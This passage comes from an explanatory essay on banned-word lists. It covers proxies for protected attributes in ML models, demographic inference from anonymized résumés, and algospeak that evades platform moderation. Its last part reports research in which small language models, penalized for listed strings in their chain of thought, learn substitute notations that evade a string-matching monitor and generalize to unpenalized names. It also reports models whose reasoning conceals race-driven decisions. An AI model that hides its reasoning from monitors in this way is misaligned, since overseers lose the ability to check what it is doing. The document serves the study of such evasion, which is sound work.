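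As far as Sapiezynski and colleagues could tell, Facebook's tool ignored every field it was supposed to ignore. They did not accuse the company of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later built a Variance Reduction System that works on who actually sees an ad, described in the section on alternatives to lists.

### Four public programmes

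Withholding an attribute has less predictable effects in models that public agencies might use. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested withholding attributes in four settings, three from work with government agencies and one using public data from a crowdfunding site for schools. In each, a model ranked cases by risk so that an organization with a limited budget could help those ranked highest.

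The researchers measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people needing help whom the model selects, between groups. When they chose models for accuracy alone, the disparities ranged from 30% to 100%. They then retrained the models without the attribute.

| Setting | Withheld attribute | Number of features | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach after jail, Kansas | Race | 3,465 | Slightly worse on average |
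| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | Median income | 1,657 | None |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | 220 | Somewhat better, with a moderate loss of precision |
| Crowdfunding for school projects, United States | Poverty level | 319 | Somewhat better |

Withholding the attribute reduced the disparity in two of the four settings but did not eliminate it in either. Those two settings had by far the fewest features, as we would expect if a model can combine many weak proxies to reconstruct a withheld attribute. In San Jose, the remaining features included house prices and census data, from which a model could largely infer an area's median income. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the settings differ in many other ways.

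A model could become less fair when it loses access to race. One possible reason, which Lamba and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the attribute can help a model learn patterns specific to the protected group. For instance, a past arrest might predict future jail bookings well in one group and poorly in another. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to use a single compromise, which may fit the smaller group worse. The researchers didn't test whether this explains the Kansas result.

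Only two of the approaches they compared consistently removed the disparities, and both set a separate score threshold for each group. Neither reduced accuracy appreciably. But an agency can't set thresholds by group without knowing each person's group, so strictly withholding the attribute everywhere would also rule out the most dependable remedy.

### The case for withholding anyway

Critics of fairness through unawareness often complain that it fails to prevent discrimination and that it makes predictions worse for everyone. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) accept the first complaint but dispute the second. They compared models trained with and without a protected attribute on two large US census datasets and a Swiss dataset of unemployed people. Removing the attribute reduced the difference between the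 groups' rates of favourable decisions by 15% to 80%. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1%, and in some runs it rose.

Part of the explanation is how logistic regression, a widely used statistical method, handles a group. It adds up the evidence from all the features as log-odds and converts the total into a probability. If sex is one of the features, every woman's total shifts by the same amount, whatever her other characteristics. Subtracting 0.75 from the total lowers a probability of 95% to about 90%, but it lowers 68% to 50%. With a cut-off at 50%, this shift can decide the outcome for a borderline candidate but makes little difference to a strong one.

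Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with a deliberately simple model that predicts whether a New Yorker earns at least $50,000. When the model used education and sex, it predicted this income for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's degree. These groups made up 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. When it used education alone, it predicted this income for 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

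Accuracy changes so little because most of the decisions that change are close calls. If someone has a 52% chance of earning above the cut-off, switching the prediction from "yes" to "no" only lowers the chance of being right from 52% to 48%. A model can reverse many such predictions without losing much accuracy, and if the people affected mostly belong to one group, the disparity changes a lot. Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* when several models are about equally accurate but behave differently.

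The same effect could matter to job seekers. Austria's employment service developed a model, not yet deployed, that would deny expensive job training to people it rated as having poor prospects. It subtracted points for being a woman and more for caring responsibilities, which it counted only for women. Höltgen and Oliver approximated the system with the Swiss data. One type of model, gradient-boosted trees, excluded 3.9% of men and 8.3% of women from job training when it was given gender. Without gender, it excluded 4.5% of men and 6.1% of women, so the gap narrowed from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6. It ranked people by risk almost as well, scoring 0.697 instead of 0.700 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

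These results are compatible with the Facebook audit. Höltgen and Oliver measured how much withholding the attribute reduced a disparity, and even in their best case about a fifth of it remained. For race in the census data, the reduction was around 20%. Their models also had far less information about each person than Facebook, which could draw on a detailed record of each user's behaviour. Without the attribute, 9 features remained in one census dataset, 15 in the other and 28 in the Swiss data.

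The models also differed in how much the withheld attribute would have improved their predictions. In the census and Swiss data, knowing the group improved accuracy by less than 1%, so reconstructing it would have helped little. The Facebook tool had to find people who resembled a source audience, and the researchers had built some of those audiences entirely from women. Being female was the most obvious thing the members of those audiences had in common, so any signal of gender would help the tool find similar people. The audit therefore tested withholding in a case where reconstructing the attribute was about as useful as it could be.

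This also suggests that withholding is worth trying when few inputs remain, the proxies are weak, and the attribute adds little to accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver recommend training a model with and without the attribute and comparing the results. They also warn against removing protected attributes by default, because in some medical settings the benefits of using them may outweigh the harms.

### What happens when training penalizes the gap itself?

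A developer can leave the attribute out of the inputs and also penalize unequal results during training. The penalty targets the outcome directly, but it can also reward a model for identifying people's groups. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognize features of faces in photographs, such as whether a person was smiling. They added a penalty that grew with the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers. They calculated the penalty from group labels but gave the networks only the photographs.

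The researchers then tried to predict each person's group from the trained network's last internal layer. They tested 72 pairs of a task and a protected attribute, each at twelve penalty strengths. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For example, when the network judged attractiveness and the groups were men and women, the accuracy of the group prediction rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

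This is probably because a network can equalize the two rates by recognizing each person's group and applying a different cut-off to each group. To check this, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did so explicitly. One output predicted the answer, another predicted the group, and a weighted sum of the two gave the decision. On several tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalized networks. The researchers could also identify people who would have received a positive decision if their apparent gender had been different.

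US employment law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that the penalized networks would therefore be unlawful in many situations, despite never receiving the protected attribute as an input. Their evidence comes from face photographs, where gender is usually easy to see, and many of the attributes they treated as protected were things like eyeglasses or a fringe. They also don't expect the same result from methods that train a network to remove information about the group. Still, every network they studied would pass a rule that only checks a model's list of inputs.

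### Language models and anonymized job applications

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applications, often after removing names and other personal details. Unlike the predictors above, a general-purpose language model has not been fitted to the employer's past decisions, so any tendency to treat groups differently comes from its earlier training. Tests from 2025 and 2026 clearly show that these models can infer a candidate's background from an anonymized résumé, but the evidence is mixed on whether this affects their decisions.

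Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies while keeping the qualifications the same. To see which details revealed a candidate's gender or ethnicity, they restored the details one category at a time and asked a model to guess. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that reaches 1 when every guess is right. For gender, the score was 0.47 both with no personal details and with languages alone. It rose to 0.77 when they added activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies as well. For ethnicity, the score was about 0.97 with languages alone.

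An employer could respond by removing languages too. To test this, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 of their résumés the same language entry, English, and varied only a short passage about community involvement, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Gender can also survive anonymization. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Gender remained strongly recoverable after the researchers had removed personal details and made the wording gender-neutral, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

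The two résumé experiments disagree on hiring outcomes. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models and found that they generally favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men over those with markers of Malay and Indian women. In one-to-one comparisons with an unmarked résumé, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help. But the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so the gap shows how models respond to strong cues and doesn't measure how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

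Chen and Xiao found almost no effect. When their models scored candidates from 0 to 100, any common difference between the minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts was less than 0.13 points. Most models also shortlisted everyone, so no disparity could appear in their shortlists. The researchers then showed how easily a test can create a disparity. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, one group appeared to be selected at only 39% of the rate of another. When they allowed ties, most models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the disparity vanished. Tan and colleagues also allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain the gap they found, but differences in the models, markers and job markets might.

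The best evidence that models sometimes use what they infer comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). The prompts also included realistic details about the employer and an instruction not to discriminate. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, the opposite of the bias against minority candidates in the Singapore experiment.

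The models might have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. To test this, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial examples to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white candidates. When they neutralized that pattern while the model read the résumés, most of the gap disappeared. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the models had inferred race and that it affected their decisions.

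Karvonen and Marks found no sign of this kind of influence in the models' written reasoning. In tests where decisions differed significantly by race or gender, neither a keyword search nor a language model's review of the reasoning found any mention of race or gender. They also looked more closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of that signal in the reasoning. A blocklist of words for race and gender would have flagged nothing in that reasoning.

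## What do banned-word lists do to speech on online platforms?

On a platform, the users do the optimizing, and banned-word lists lead some of them to spell or phrase things differently. The lists also block a lot of speech that breaks no rule.

A platform that restricts a word may delete posts containing it, leave them out of search results or recommend them to fewer people. Users notice and try variants. The variants that readers still understand spread until the platform adds them to the list too. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem with a community of users in place of the AI.

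*Algospeak* is the popular name for wording that people alter to get past automated moderation. Some variants sound roughly like the original word, such as "seggs" for "sex". Others replace a letter with a symbol or use a different word, such as "unalive" for "dead". TikTok creators also use gestures, as Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) note in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*.

A variant has to be strange enough to pass the filter but familiar enough to read. Suppose that three ways of writing the same word do as follows (the numbers are made up):

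| Wording | Chance of passing the filter | Readers who understand it | Passes and is understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Slightly altered | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Heavily altered | 95% | 30% | 29% |

The slightly altered form does best. If the platform improves its filter so that only 20% of slightly altered posts get through, that form drops to 19% and the heavily altered one does best, at 29%. The better filter pushes the wording further from the original, but users also lose a large part of their audience. A filter that people evade can therefore still reduce how far a message spreads.

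*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this trade-off with seven language models and 700 examples, all about COVID-19 misinformation in English. As the wording became more altered, the models detected less of it and also understood less of it. People who have already learned a code presumably understand it better than a model that hasn't, so a real community may lose less understanding than the models in this experiment did.

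### Instagram's restrictions on eating-disorder hashtags

In 2012 Instagram restricted several hashtags, the searchable labels attached to posts, because people were using them to promote eating disorders. It stopped returning search results for some and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied the aftermath in about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The case is unusually clear because everyone agrees that the restriction existed and roughly when it began.

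The researchers identified 17 restricted hashtags, then found 672 variants by searching the posts for similar spellings and checking the results by hand. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) later reanalysed the data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* and found that 51% of the posts contained a variant but none of the 17 original hashtags. A list of those 17 would have missed all of these posts.

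Variants became more common after the restriction, and their spelling moved further from the original. Stewart and colleagues measured the difference in spelling by edit distance, the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one spelling into the other. Variants three or four edits away grew especially fast.

An eight-letter word has more than 400 possible spellings one edit away and roughly 90,000 two edits away, which is too many to list by hand. A program can instead measure how many edits separate a word from a banned one, but it will also catch ordinary words. A rule against anything within one edit of "kill" would block "will", "bill" and "skill".

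The community used only a tiny fraction of the possible spellings. A hashtag is useful only if other people know to search for it, and a moderator can find any spelling that thousands of users can find, so the owner of a list has a fair chance of catching up, at least for a while. But users can also avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which no word list can cover. Ysabel Gerrard, who studies social media, reported in Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) that some had started doing this.

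The Instagram data alone can't show that the restriction caused the new spellings, because unusual spellings might have been spreading everywhere at the time. Stewart and colleagues therefore looked at Twitter, which had not restricted these hashtags. On Instagram, the share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restriction than before it. On Twitter, the difference was 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The Twitter variants were also much closer to the original hashtags. Of 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had a variant that differed from the original by more than one edit.

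This is good evidence that the restriction changed how people spelled the hashtags, but it isn't conclusive, since the Twitter sample had only 4,043 tweets and the two platforms had different users. Instagram's restriction also prevented the researchers from searching directly for many of the banned hashtags. They found posts through other hashtags, so they may have missed posts that carried only a banned one. I would therefore put more weight on the change over time than on the overall levels (a variant appeared in 51.9% of posts on Instagram and 15.0% on Twitter).

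The restriction may not have made things worse, despite the headline of Georgia Tech's press release about the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), which continues "It Makes It Worse". Posts with variants did discuss self-harm, isolation and suicide more often, and they attracted more engagement. But the people who took the trouble to learn new spellings may have been the most committed to begin with. If the restriction put off casual users, the remaining posts would look more extreme on average even if nobody's behaviour had got worse.

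Stewart and colleagues retested engagement, controlling for each member's usual popularity and other factors. Using a variant made no measurable difference to a post's likes. Each additional edit was associated with about 1% more likes but had no detectable link with comments. These results don't show how many people would have seen the material if Instagram had left the hashtags alone.

Newcomers drove the change in spelling, and many members went back to standard spellings over time. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some of the "newcomers" may have been banned users who returned with new accounts and took more care to avoid a second ban. They couldn't check this, but it would mean that enforcement was producing the more distant variants.

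### What lists block by mistake

Some of the best numbers on mistaken blocking come from a list that nobody was trying to evade. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a huge collection of web pages that developers have used to train language models. Its creators dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter and examined what the filter had removed.

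The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text because they were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single match tends to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and the words occur independently, the rule removes about 4% of 400-word pages and 13% of 1,400-word pages.

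Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, since a page about politics can be abusive. But when the researchers read a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

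The errors also fell unevenly across dialects. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so these figures describe the language of a page and not its author. One reason for the gap is that whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and to whom. A list treats a slur the same way whether members of a group have reclaimed it or an outsider uses it to insult them.

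African American English makes up 0.07% of the filtered collection. The removal rate implies that its share was about 0.11% before filtering, so the list reduced that share but was not the main reason the dialect was scarce. Dodge and colleagues also point out that writing can be hateful or lewd without using any listed word, for instance through innuendo. They recommend against using blocklists to filter web text for such collections.

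Mistakes like these give people a reason to reword harmless posts. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most had received at least one violation notice, always for content the researchers considered benign. A queer creator said TikTok took down their videos as hate speech whenever they used a reclaimed slur in writing. A sex educator used an emoji to try to avoid a violation for sexual content.

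The researchers found these creators by searching for algospeak, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how often TikTok makes such mistakes. The interviews do show why the owner of a list can't treat altered wording as a sign of guilt. If sex educators and pornographers both write "seggs", adding it to the list blocks the educators a second time.

Several creators said that altering words also got in the way of making good videos, and one complained of spending more time dodging the "community guidelines bot" than creating anything helpful. Some of their audiences, however, found the altered words funny.

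### Do people know what is on the list?

Users mostly have to guess what a platform restricts. Five of the TikTok creators suspected *shadowbanning*, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author. Three others thought creators might be blaming shadowbanning for videos that simply hadn't done well. One of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

A false belief about banned words could survive partly by chance. Suppose a platform has no list, and each video is equally likely to do better or worse than its creator's average. If 1,000 creators stop using a suspicious word, about 125 of them will see their next three videos all beat their average. Some will conclude that avoiding the word worked and tell others, while the creators whose views fell will have less to tell.

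For *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 Chinese videos that summarize films, from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers. Zhao searched the captions for Chinese characters that the creators had replaced with Latin letters spelling out some or all of the sound. A language model suggested what each altered term stood for, and Zhao checked the suggestions by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 terms.

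About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered term. These are minimums because Zhao didn't count emojis, split words or other substitutions. Creators altered words about killing most often (5.5% of appearances), followed by words about poison and drugs (4.3%). Across the whole dictionary of supposedly dangerous words, they altered less than 3% of appearances. The YouTube captions don't show whether using the unaltered words reduced views on Douyin.

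Zhao also tried two commercial tools that creators use to check their text for risky words. Of 171 words that creators had altered in a sample of captions, the tools together flagged only 61. They also raised thousands of flags for words creators had left alone. The tools' makers have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the flags are weak evidence of what any platform blocks. But the mismatch suggests that creators have no agreed list in mind.

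A Douyin vice-president has dismissed some of the supposedly banned words as rumours and said the restrictions apply only to online selling. Douyin has also said it can recognize sensitive words after people alter them. If both statements are true, many of these creators are altering their captions needlessly. But a platform has reasons to play down its restrictions, and Zhao could not inspect Douyin's system.

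One comparison suggests that creators respond to a rule when they know it exists. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". Creators altered such words 3.0% of the time in videos containing a sponsor's advertisement, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about poison and drugs, the rate was lower in the sponsored videos (2.6%) than in the others (5.4%). Only 498 videos had such advertisements, and Zhao couldn't explain the lower rate.

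A list can also suppress speech without producing any altered words. Zhao's dictionary contained hardly any variants of the most politically sensitive terms, such as the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Zhao attributes this to creators avoiding those subjects entirely because the penalties are too severe. So a study that counts altered words will miss the cases where a restriction works best.

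Research on Arabic has similar limits. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, collected Facebook posts to study how users disguised pro-Palestinian messages, particularly after evictions in East Jerusalem in 2021 and the start of the war in October 2023. Users split words into syllables, among other techniques, and their preferred keywords varied by region. Hosny and Nasef also describe users' reports of deleted posts and shadowbanning. But collecting altered posts can't show what would have happened to the same posts in ordinary spelling.

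The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found a similar belief in North Africa, where speakers of Maghrebi Arabic use algospeak because they think platforms are censoring them for political reasons (CDT, 2024). Many also organize mass reporting of other people's posts to make up for reporting tools that don't work well.

Testing whether a word is restricted requires publishing otherwise identical posts with and without it many times and comparing what happens, which none of these studies did. The Instagram case is much stronger because the restriction was public. In the others, altered wording is evidence of what people believe, but it doesn't establish that a list exists or has failed. Calhoun and Fawcett found that algospeak on TikTok had even spread to posts at little risk of removal, where people used it to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics.

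### What platforms use besides word lists

Large platforms now rely heavily on *classifiers*, models that estimate from examples how likely a post is to break a rule. TikTok combines automated review with human moderators. A classifier can take the rest of a post into account, so changing one word may not be enough to get past it. Some of the TikTok creators had concluded the same and switched to emojis or gestures, which they thought would be harder to detect.

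A classifier can still block too much if the platform removes posts at low confidence. Waging Nonviolence (2025), an outlet that covers activist movements, reports that Meta's automated tools removed content in the West Bank and Gaza at confidence levels as low as 25%. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, three out of four posts it removes at exactly 25% break no rule. Users there may well be losing harmless posts, but because of this low threshold rather than the list of words they blame.

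Platforms can also respond to a word without blocking it. Chancellor suggested that Instagram let people search for the restricted hashtags but show them links to help organizations, or offer recovery-related terms in the search box. This would give users less reason to invent new spellings, since the original ones would still work.

Language models make better classifiers possible, but recent tests show that new codes still cause errors. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), whose title pairs two phrases that sound similar in Chinese, tested whether several models could detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. A small Qwen model was right most often when it flagged a review, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall balance.

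The prompt in that test defined coded language and gave examples of the kinds to look for. A platform can't give examples of a kind that nobody has noticed yet. The models were also well behind today's best. Stronger ones would probably do better, but a platform that has to screen every post has good reason to use something cheap.

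## What happens when a model is penalized for listed strings in its reasoning?

Skaf and colleagues trained small language models with a reward equal to the task score minus a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. The models kept reasoning in much the same way but wrote the listed items in some other form. They did this on all three kinds of problem tested: multiplying two numbers, tracking a coin through a series of flips, and answering questions about characters in a story. On the coin problem, only one of the three main training runs produced substitutes. No prompt suggested a workaround, and the only pressure to find one came from the reward.

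### Multiplication and a growing list

The multiplication model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has about three billion parameters and needs to break a problem such as 234 × 789 into steps. It could have avoided every forbidden string by writing no steps. To prevent that, Skaf and colleagues deducted 2 from the reward for any response of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer. A correct answer earned 1, so a short response could earn at most −1. The penalty for forbidden strings approached 1 but never reached it, so even a long, wrong response full of them earned more than a short, correct one.

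The researchers first trained the model on the task without a penalty, because a model that could already solve the problems seemed to get around the list more easily. They then penalized one string, the asterisk the model used as a multiplication sign, and the model switched to an ordinary word for multiplication. When they extended the list to seven strings, including that word, the model switched to a different mathematical notation. They then used another language model to generate synonyms, which expanded the list to about 70 strings. This time the model switched to a character that looks much like the asterisk but that a computer stores as a different symbol.

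These runs took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes on two processors rented for about $8 an hour, so going from one string to 70 added 50 minutes of training. It also made the list cruder, since the seven-string version already penalized "and" and "by", which appear in many sentences unrelated to multiplication.

The last list presumably had very high coverage, since it contained the model's original sign and dozens of alternatives. It still failed, as the log-odds account predicts, because a single unlisted form could earn the full reward. Each substitute closely resembled the one before it, as in Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy.

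Multiplying is harmless, but the forbidden strings stood in for language that a developer might want to keep out of a model's reasoning, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The experiment shows how the penalty affected the model's wording when the task still rewarded the underlying reasoning.

### Does the new notation do any work?

In the coin task, the model is told which side of a coin is showing and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it has to give the final side. Skaf and colleagues penalized the words "heads" and "tails" from the fifth training step, their shortened forms from the tenth, and their initials from the thirtieth. In the successful run, the model replaced the words with two letters that have no obvious connection to a coin. Other runs produced different pairs.

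It's worth working out what the reward favoured here. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time when it reasons, and that its reasoning names a side ten times. With the penalty that the researchers used for this task, 1 − e^(−0.075*n*) for *n* forbidden strings, the average rewards are as follows:

| Way of answering | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Guess at once, in 30 tokens or fewer | −1.45 |
| Reason in the listed words | 0.45 |
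| Write unrelated filler, then guess | 0.55 |
| Reason in an unlisted notation | 0.98 |

When honest reasoning in the listed words names a side eight or more times, a model earns more reward by writing filler and guessing. A model that did this would avoid every listed string but answer wrongly half the time.

When forbidden strings disappear from a model's chain of thought, the monitor's output doesn't show why. The model may no longer be solving the problem, as in the filler example. It may be working out the answer internally while writing text that contributes nothing. Or it may be continuing its old reasoning in a new notation. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning *load-bearing* when the model uses particular words or symbols in it to reach the answer, and they devised a test for this.

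The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning on 320 coin problems and let the model continue from there. The model got 98% right both with no opening supplied and with a neutral opening that only labelled the first flip, so supplying an opening did not by itself reduce accuracy. They then added one of the model's two code letters after the label, using the same letter on every problem regardless of what the coin had done. Accuracy fell to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other.

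A fixed letter is wrong on about half the problems. Since each flip is described relative to the last, an error at the first flip carries through to the end and reverses the answer. A model that always trusted the letter would therefore score about 50%. Assuming the tested model still got 98% right where the letter was correct, it recovered from a wrong letter only about 13% of the time. With 320 problems, sampling error is around three percentage points, so the true recovery rate could easily be lower. The model was reading and relying on its own code.

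A model can use its written working without needing it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, ran a similar test on other models by corrupting single values in their written working. They caution that such a test only shows whether a model follows its written working or its internal calculation when the two disagree. They also found that much stronger models can solve most short problems of this type without writing anything down. In the experiment by Skaf and colleagues, the small model did use its notation to reach its answers, but a stronger model might have dropped the notation altogether.

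### Why did only one of three runs succeed?

Skaf and colleagues ran the final version of the coin experiment from three random starting points, for six hours each. Only one run converged, even after a lot of tuning to help the model explore. They made its outputs more random and rewarded variety. They also shaped the penalty so that using fewer forbidden strings always increased the reward. In the example above, removing the first of the ten forbidden strings increases the reward by about 0.04, and removing the last increases it by 0.07.

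The hard part seems to have been finding a notation at all. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt suggested a pair of replacement words. Training also sped up when the researchers added ready-made, high-reward solutions to the batches of attempts, and it kept getting faster as they added more, up to a tenth of the batch.

This fits the earlier point that training can only reinforce what a model tries. The model already writes synonyms for "multiply" now and then, but it hardly ever uses an arbitrary letter for one side of a coin. Even if it did so once, it would also have to use the letter consistently and interpret it correctly later. The researchers take this as weak evidence that models trained by standard methods may struggle to discover a purely arbitrary code without help.

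That is the most encouraging result in the paper for the owner of a list. A list that covers every natural way of expressing an idea may keep working for an entire training run, at least with a small model. Covering every natural expression was feasible for the two sides of a coin, but it would be much harder for an idea like "this test can be fooled", which people can express in many ways using ordinary words.

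### Names the model was never penalized for

A developer can deal with any single substitute by adding it to the list. The story experiment tested whether a model learns something broader than a set of substitutes.

Skaf and colleagues trained a model of about seven billion parameters on questions about a large set of computer-generated stories. The questions asked what the characters know and believe, such as the room where one character thinks another will look for a briefcase. The researchers penalized the model whenever its reasoning contained the name of a character from the training stories. Every 96 steps, they ran it on separate test stories, which included names that never appeared in training, and checked by hand how it referred to the characters.

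The first reward added a score for the answer to a score for avoiding names, and the model began to ignore the question and produce random text with no names in it. The revised reward used the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either score is low. A model that scores 0 on the question and 1 on avoiding names gets 0.5 from an ordinary average and 0 from a harmonic mean.

With this change, the model's use of names fell quickly. Its answers got worse as its use of them approached zero, then recovered as it began referring to the characters in other ways, such as nicknames, initials or generic nouns. Some names remained, so the list would still have caught part of the reasoning. Most importantly, in the test stories the model also wrote fewer of the names it had never been penalized for, and it began replacing them almost as soon as it began replacing the penalized ones.

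Small details of the set-up influenced which replacements the model chose. In early experiments, the instructions asked for answers in lower case, and the model wrote the characters' names in lower case too. The monitor missed them because it was looking for capitalized names. The researchers hadn't meant to suggest this, and they removed the instruction from later prompts.

Generalization matters more than any particular substitute because it undermines an obvious precaution. Suppose a developer has 100 suspicious phrases, penalizes 50 of them in training and keeps the other 50 back as a check. The check works if the model learns 50 separate substitutions, because the held-back phrases will still appear in its reasoning. But if the model learns to replace phrases of that type, both halves of the list will stop appearing, which will seem to be independent confirmation that the problem is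 gone. The unseen names in the test stories were in effect a held-back list, and they became less frequent too.

The result also bears on Stuart Armstrong's hope that a system could learn the rule behind a series of patches. This model did learn that the listed items were all names, but the easiest way to satisfy a rule about names is to call people something else. The penalty never discouraged the model from reasoning about those people, which the task encouraged it to do.

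The evidence has some weaknesses. Skaf and colleagues ran the load-bearing test only on the coin task, so no single experiment shows both that the model relies on its new notation and that the habit spreads to unlisted items. In the story task, the best evidence that the replacements were useful is that the model's scores dipped and then recovered. Some of the reasoning they reproduce is muddled. In one case the model decided that a name in the question must be a typo and answered about a different character, which avoids the listed name but is hardly a code.

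Names are also an unusually well-defined category. The researchers worry that penalizing something minor, like swearing, could teach a model a general habit of concealment that later leads it to hide something serious. Their experiments don't test this. Generalizing from one person's name to another's is a much smaller step than generalizing from swear words to plans for sabotage.

### Can a person still read the new notation?

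A person can mostly still follow the reasoning. Anyone who reads the coin reasoning alongside the problem can see that two letters stand for the two sides, and a nickname or a set of initials is even easier to recognize. The models learned to get past a program that searches for exact strings, and nothing in their reward penalized reasoning that a person or another language model could follow. Skaf and colleagues define concealment relative to a particular monitor because a better one may easily catch text that the first one misses.

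Schulz and colleagues found that models readily learn to reason in an altered notation. Models find it much harder to hide working reasoning inside innocent-looking text about something else, although some managed it after extensive training on worked examples or on a task full of arbitrary choices. This helps people who read a model's reasoning, since they can notice strange notation, but a word list fails as soon as the notation changes.

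The experiments by Skaf and colleagues have other limits. Their models had three and seven billion parameters, while the largest that Schulz and colleagues trained had 975 billion. They used toy tasks and penalized harmless words, so the results don't show a model concealing a plan to cheat. It isn't clear how model size would affect the results. A larger model can express the same idea in more ways and should find an unlisted wording sooner, but it may also need less written reasoning and leave the topic out.

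### Can a model keep words out of its reasoning when asked?

If a model can avoid certain words in its CoT on request, training has much less to discover. In early 2026, models seemed barely able to do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words relevant to the problem or to write only in lower case. The share of attempts that complied, which OpenAI calls *CoT controllability*, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%.

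The models generally understood the instruction. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Larger models did somewhat better, and models that reasoned for longer did worse. In one small open model, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

OpenAI described this as reassuring, with two reservations. The first is that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what a model might do in pursuit of its own ends. The second is that low controllability doesn't protect the CoT if developers put training pressure on it directly. This second reservation applies to the experiments above, because thousands of rewarded attempts can teach a small model to avoid a word even if it can't do so when instructed.

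OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported less reassuring results for the company's new flagship model on the question-answering part of the same test. Long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning, so the fairest comparison is between CoTs of similar length. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model separately, measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

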